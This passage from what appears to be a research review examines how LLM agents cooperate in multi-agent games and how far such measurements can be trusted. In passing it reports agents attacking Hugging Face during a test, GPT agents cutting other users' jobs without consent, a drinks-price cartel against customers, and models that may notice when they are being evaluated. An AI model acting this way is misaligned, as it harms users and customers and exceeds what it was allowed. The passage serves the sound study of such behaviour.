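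Many models treated the score as the chance $b$ that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $2b$ and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better if $b$ is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice can be evidence of what a similar player will do without causing it. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected for that reason.

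The same reasoning gives a threshold of one half in the three-player public goods game, where contributing is worth $0.5 + b$ and holding back is worth 1. However, Kundu and colleagues found that similarity-based cooperation became very difficult with more than two players, so the striking results apply to pairs.

The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was informative. When the prompt stated that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised it as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Three other models cooperated after reading only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. An agent could exploit such models by claiming to be like them.

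Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for five models from how often their answers to existing tests agreed. The models achieved 73% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores came from moral questions, but 2% when they came from a very hard knowledge test. When the models judged their similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations on the knowledge test, they achieved 62%. The answers were as different as before, but the models considered themselves much more alike.

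The ranking puts the best score based on agreement just above mediation, but it appears to compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, that score, 73%, is lower than the figures for contracts, mediation and repetition, though the models weren't the same.

### Labels that divide a group

Knowing which agents are alike can also harm a group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (September 2026), Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open models and gave each group a shared goal. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, they had to agree on whom to remove, one agent at a time, until only a few were left. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. Agents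 gained nothing if a member of their own family won or survived.

The researchers ran each setup 50 times and changed only what the agents knew about one another. When agents could see each other's model family, they followed the votes of those with the same label, and the group split along family lines. This happened in all 24 experiments with visible labels and in none of the 12 without them.

When the labels were shuffled, the groups mostly formed around the false labels rather than the models actually running, which showed that the labels caused the split. The groups also formed when the labels were colours such as teal and coral, so the reputation of a particular developer wasn't necessary.

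On average, groups with labels took 30% more rounds and produced 55% more tokens than groups without them, and their success rate was 81% rather than 96%. Labels tended to do more harm in larger groups. In the removal game, they reduced the success rate by 11% with nine agents and by 39% with twelve. With 25 agents, no labelled group finished in time, but only 8 of 100 unlabelled groups did.

Del Giudice and colleagues call this a loss of cooperation, but all the agents wanted the same result, so the experiment measures how well they coordinated. It doesn't show that labels make agents more selfish when their interests conflict. The finding still suggests a risk in using similarity scores in a mixed group, because each agent would learn that it resembles some members more than others, though nobody has tested the scores in such a group.

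### Rivalry between teams

In people, competition between groups may encourage cooperation within them. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea with two teams of three agents. Every match was a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players, so no interaction involved more than two agents at once. The researchers used three small models that are now dated, and ran five tournaments per model under each condition:

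| Condition | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 reasoning | Cogito 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teams, everyone plays everyone | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Teams, matches only against rivals | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Teams, matches against rivals and teammates | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 made the highest share of cooperative moves when rivalry was combined with matches between teammates, mainly because teammates cooperated with each other. Cogito cooperated most when it played only against rivals. It also did worse on the questions that the researchers asked after each match to test understanding of the game.

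In the first round of each match, agents didn't know whom they were facing. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of these rounds in the combined condition, compared with 27% without teams, and Phi-4 cooperated in 43%, compared with 29%.

The agents' goal also changed, so rivalry isn't the only possible explanation. Agents without teams had to maximise only their own score, while those in the combined condition had to maximise their team's score too. Under the payoffs in their instructions, two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. To raise its team's score, an agent should therefore cooperate with a teammate even if there is no rival.

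The change of goal could explain the higher first-round cooperation too, since two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates. Tonini and Galke could separate the explanations by giving agents a team goal without a rival team. Their study shows that a shared score plus rivalry can raise cooperation in two small models, but it doesn't show that rivalry does so by itself.

### Who enforces the rules?

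CoopEval's software collected every payment and carried out every mediator's plan. On an open network, an agent that owes money may disappear, and a supposedly neutral mediator may work for one of the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a dishonest mediator could get 3 points for the player it favours and leave the other with nothing.

Contracts can survive some failures of enforcement. If a lone defector owes $t$ and has to pay with probability $q$, an agent that maximises its average payoff will cooperate when

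$$q\,t > 1$$

A payment of 1.5 therefore works if the cooperator can collect it more than two-thirds of the time, and a payment of 3 works if it can do so more than a third of the time. However, an agent that defects by mistake also has to pay the larger penalty. The players could also leave deposits with a third party, but they would then have to trust that party.

Some benefits can't be transferred. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which would be worth less to the player who received it as compensation.

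The simplest answer to the objection is repetition, which needs neither payments nor a mediator. Its 99% result after selection suggests that capable models can cooperate without outside enforcement. But players still have to recognise one another between rounds. An agent that can return under a new name escapes retaliation. It might even be treated better, because the models in CoopEval cooperated more with newcomers than with partners that had just cooperated.

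Cryptographic signatures, like those agents adopted in the OpenAI incident, are a partial solution. A signature shows that two messages came from holders of the same key, but it can't stop one owner from creating a hundred keys. Anyone who steals a key can also use the agent's reputation.

Del Giudice and colleagues propose that a central orchestrator record which model each agent runs on, for accountability, while the agents see only relevant information about one another's abilities. Agents could still have reputations under this arrangement. Even the agents without family labels could tell their peers apart well enough to vote for them, so the harm came from labels that several agents shared. A company can run such an orchestrator for its own agents, but participants in an open network would first have to agree on who should run it.

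Kundu and colleagues warn against using any signal of similarity that agents can't verify. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing games in which agents can read each other's program code before they act. Agents could then check some of what they would otherwise have to trust, although a language model's code reveals much less about what it will do than a short program's code does.

Reliable enforcement would also help agents cooperate against outsiders. If the sellers in Vending-Bench Arena's drinks cartel had been able to sign an enforceable contract, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to pay a penalty for undercutting the others, and customers would probably have kept paying the agreed price.

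## How far can these measurements be trusted?

A contract or a team lead that seemed to raise cooperation in an experiment will help in practice only if the experiment measured cooperation. Many experiments partly measure something else, such as how well a model follows a required format.

### When rankings reward avoiding mistakes

For a contest at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 76 teams entered 944 agents in a live arena. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the organisers' report, examines what the rankings measured in each of the contest's four games.

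| Game | Players | What they do | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Talk, then choose whether to cooperate with each of the other two | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Secretly divide a fixed number of troops among battlefields | 8.5% |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | Give one-word clues to help a teammate find words on a board | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Debate and vote to find hidden killers, as in Werewolf | 50.3% |

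An error is a move that breaks the rules, such as a clue that gives away a hidden word. In Codenames, an illegal clue ended the game at once. In Secret Mafia, the program corrected most errors, but a second error in a row was fatal.

Forfeits like these can put a weaker player ahead of a stronger one. Suppose agent A never forfeits and wins half of the games played to the end. Agent B wins 65% of such games but forfeits a quarter of all its games by breaking the rules. If opponents forfeit 30% of the games that each agent does not forfeit itself, A wins 65% of its games ($0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.50$) and B wins 57% ($0.75 \times (0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.65)$).

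In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games. Other players made errors in 129 of the 130, and 61 ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game, which left little time for deception or detective work.

The organisers conclude that rankings in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma reflect strategic skill, while rankings in Codenames reflect both skill and rule-following. They think a high rank in Secret Mafia mostly reflects surviving other players' errors. They suggest interpreting any leaderboard the way they interpret Secret Mafia's if more than about 30% of its games contain an error and the median game that ends early does so before half its expected length.

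In the prisoner's dilemma, the program replaced every invalid move with "cooperate", which made the results look cleaner than they were. Malenfant's program counted an invalid first move as a refusal to pay for information. A model that formatted its moves poorly would therefore look generous in the first test and selfish in the second.

A high rank in the prisoner's dilemma is also weak evidence of cooperation. Whoever finished with the highest total got 1 point, and everyone else lost 1. Three players who always cooperated would tie and get 1 point each, as would three who always defected. Each player also chose separately how to treat each of the others, so it could punish a defector without hurting anyone else, which isn't possible in a public goods game. The arena's clearest rankings thus come from a two-player contest and this set of linked pairs, and its least reliable ranking comes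 from its largest group.

### Wording, order and language

Translating the instructions can change how much agents contribute. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used a three-player public goods game in English and Vietnamese. In each of ten rounds, an agent either put 10 units into the pot or kept them, and the pot was multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split equally. Agents contributed more at higher multipliers, which makes sense because keeping the units leaves a player 6.33 units better off per round at the lowest multiplier and only 0.33 at the highest.

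Among agents told to be cooperative, the contribution rate also differed between the two languages by up to 29 percentage points. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, which contributed much more in English.

The other two models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. All three are now long out of date, and the published averages come from only six to ten runs per model. The findings also conflict. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues conclude that English raised cooperation in every model, but in their results Mistral Large contributed about equally in both languages. For the two-player games, they link Vietnamese to more defection in the main text but to more unconditional cooperation in an appendix.

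Models may behave differently in different languages because they pick up different cultural norms from the texts in each. In some cases, misunderstanding may be a simpler explanation. In one Vietnamese version of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the small penalties and tried to maximise them. Translating GovSim's prompts into Japanese, by contrast, made little difference.

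Much smaller changes, such as the order in which moves are listed, can also affect results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 small open models on several classic games. Changes to the content or setup, such as adding a selfish persona, shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, compared with 8 of 71 for changes that only rearranged the same information. Some of those 8 shifts were large. Listing the same two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1-8B.

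One remedy is to repeat each game with several wordings and report the range of results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does this for a prisoner's dilemma, varying the framing and the format of the game's history while keeping the payoffs fixed. Researchers who also translate the prompt should check separately that the model understands the payoffs in each language.

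### What happens when researchers disguise the game?

A model may recognise a textbook game and respond to its vocabulary instead of its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested this by disguising a repeated prisoner's dilemma step by step. Defecting remained each player's best choice in any single round. These are the cooperation rates:

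| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, different payoff numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| The same, with moves called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, but about half the time or less when the labels were neutral. The smallest model cooperated more with neutral labels, so disguising the game doesn't simply reveal hidden selfishness. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated six more dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

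These are two-player games with models from 2024, and results for the disguised version varied widely between runs. The results still show that a cooperation rate from the named game may depend more on two words in the prompt than on how a model weighs payoffs.

Asking a model whether it recognises a game is a poor substitute for disguising the game. Bin Tareaf asked models to name each game from its instructions, and their answers did not predict any of their behaviour.

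A more informative test changes the payoffs so that the textbook answer is no longer the best one. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, cooperating was the best choice in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds, as if it were playing the ordinary game, where defecting in the last round is safe because nobody can retaliate. Three of the ten models with usable results defected in the final round even though they had no incentive to do so.

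Suspecting a test is different from recognising a game. *Value Leakage* (2026), which isn't about games, uses a scale to rate a model's output for signs that the model suspects it is being evaluated. These signs include hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a simulated environment. Researchers could use such a scale in group experiments, where checks of this kind seem to be rare, but the scale would miss any suspicion that the model didn't write down.

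An abstract game is easy to recognize as an experiment, so it would be more useful to give agents the same shared task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once as ordinary work. Knowing they're being tested could make agents behave better or worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, so this knowledge doesn't guarantee good conduct.

### Why ten agents are not ten observations

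Agents in one group influence one another, as those on OpenAI's message board did, so they provide less information than the same number of independent agents. To find the equivalent number of independent agents in an experiment with several groups, researchers divide the total by the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents in a group and $\rho$ is again the correlation between two agents' decisions. With 20 groups of 10 agents and a correlation of 0.5, $D = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 200 agents provide as much information as about 36 independent agents.

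If 60% of the agents contribute, treating them as independent gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, but the correct margin is about 16 points. Making the groups larger barely helps, since 20 groups of 100 agents provide only about as much information as 40 independent agents. Adding groups helps more, since 40 groups of 10 agents provide about as much information as 73 independent agents.

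Decisions in successive rounds are also related. In the English and Vietnamese study, GPT-4o's averages come from six runs, each with three agents and ten rounds, for a total of 180 decisions. If the correlation between decisions in the same run were 0.5, those 180 decisions would provide only as much information as about 12 independent ones.

Testing more groups can't correct a flaw that all the groups share. In another of Bin Tareaf's experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each proposed one of ten names, aiming to match its partner. With five of the models, both agents in each of the first 20 pairs chose the first name in the list. The groups seemed to have agreed on a convention without any negotiation.

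In the original experiment, every agent saw the names in the same order, and groups running on these five models settled on a name after 50 interactions, the fewest the test could detect. When each agent got its own order, the groups took 75 to 129 interactions. They still reached agreement, but the shared order had made it look instantaneous. Repeating the original experiment would not have revealed this error.

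These measurements are more trustworthy when researchers treat each group as one observation, add more groups rather than more agents per group, and vary the wording and order of options between groups.

### Models in place of people

Many tests use simulated people, such as the consumers in Magentic Marketplace. Bin Tareaf's comparison with human experiments suggests that simulated people may become less realistic as an interaction continues. In the first round of a public goods game, 8 of 11 models contributed amounts close to the human average, but by the tenth round, none did. Letting players punish free-riders usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that could be compared. These were small models, and stronger ones might imitate people better.

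Some questions can only be answered with real users. A simulation could have measured what people with weaker agents lost in Anthropic's Project Deal, but not whether they noticed. Researchers can run a small version of a test with real users to check whether simulated users behave similarly.

A model used as a judge can distort results even if it's usually right. Suppose agents make false claims in 5% of their messages. The judge catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of honest messages. It will flag $0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.10$, or 14%, of all messages, nearly three times the true rate. If $q$ is the share it flags, $s$ the share of false claims it catches and $f$ the share of honest messages it wrongly flags, researchers can correct the result:

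$$\text{true rate} = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.05$$

To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions. Paliskara and colleagues didn't do this when they used Opus 5 to look for unfounded claims by agents, some of which also ran on Opus 5. Researchers can avoid the problem when a program can measure the result, such as the number of units paid into a pot.

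### The software around the model

A score reflects both the model and its harness. One team in the *MINDGAMES* contest added a layer for memory and deduction to its Secret Mafia agent, and the agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger one, the same design won 45% of the time. Elsewhere in the contest, a trained 8-billion-parameter model finished ahead of agents running on GPT-5.

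The amount of history in the prompt can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports cooperation rates in four social dilemmas for histories of different lengths. Without reasoning, Llama-4-Scout cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma at every length. In another dilemma, it cooperated 99.3% of the time with a history length of three and never with a length of five. With a length of 80, it averaged 66.6% over three runs with a standard deviation of 46.9, about what two runs near 100% and one near zero would produce.

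Tewolde and colleagues' results on repetition and reputation might have been different if they had used two or five past rounds instead of three.

Having a model reason before it answers, or changing how it chooses words, can also reverse a result. In the named prisoner's dilemma that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, Llama-3-70B always cooperated if it had to give only a move, and almost never if it reasoned step by step first. In one of the randomly generated dilemmas, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated 98% of the time when it always chose the most probable next word, but 1% of the time when it chose words partly at random. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree even if neither contains a mistake. To find out whether a result depends on the harness, researchers need to test the model with at least two harnesses.

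### How quickly results go out of date

A result measured on one version of a model can reverse in the next. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and the later Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in all of them. Other models may also change between versions, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs across both developers and generations of models.

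A model's rating depends on its opponents, so it can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in games like theirs, researchers can measure an agent's performance only relative to a particular population of agents.

As a partial remedy, the MINDGAMES organisers offer a fixed set of strong opponents that make relatively few errors. A new agent plays 198 games against them, and only its own rating changes. Simple scripted opponents are even easier to preserve. Fixed opponents make scores comparable over time, but they will increasingly differ from the agents in use, and developers can train agents to beat them. One team's agents in the contest learned to exploit particular ways of dividing troops in Colonel Blotto and ended up always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

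### Do game scores predict conduct in realistic tasks?

Researchers could directly test whether models that cooperate in a game also cooperate in a realistic task by giving the same models both, using the same harness. They would need many models, because with only six, as in CoopEval, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.44 for 20 models.

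The evidence so far is mostly indirect and not encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol was a reliable cooperator in Malenfant's game, but GPT agents cut other users' jobs without consent when they shared a computing budget, and Sol undercut its own minimum price in Vending-Bench Arena. The tests had different goals and instructions, which may explain the contrast, but users could not have predicted the other behavior from the game score alone.

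The disguised dilemmas showed that results don't carry over reliably even from one abstract game to another, so a score from the named game is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it manages somebody's calendar.

Incidents on the open internet can't make up for the limits of these measurements, because observers rarely know the agents' instructions. Games are better for finding out what changes an agent's behavior, since researchers can alter one thing at a time. Tests in which agents share a budget or codebase are a safer basis for predicting how they will behave at work.

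### What a multi-party evaluation should report

- How many games contained invalid moves, who made them and how the program scored them. Other players' errors affected nearly all of the top Secret Mafia agent's games.
- Contributions and payoffs as well as ranks, because three constant defectors in the MINDGAMES prisoner's dilemma score the same as three constant cooperators.
- Results for several wordings, orders of options and languages. Swapping two moves in a list cost one model 58 points of cooperation.
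- Results with neutral labels and changed payoffs, since three models stopped cooperating reliably when the words Cooperate and Defect disappeared.
- Results with different partners and stakes, because self-play can hide a fixed habit.
- The number of separate groups, with margins of error based on groups. Two hundred agents may carry the information of 36.
- How well any model judges and simulated users agree with people. A judge that is right 90% of the time can nearly triple the apparent rate of false claims.
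- The exact model, date, harness, length of memory and sampling settings, because a slightly longer history took Llama-4-Scout from almost full cooperation to none.
- Results from at least one realistic task with the same agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's reliability in a game gave no hint that it would undercut its own price agreement.
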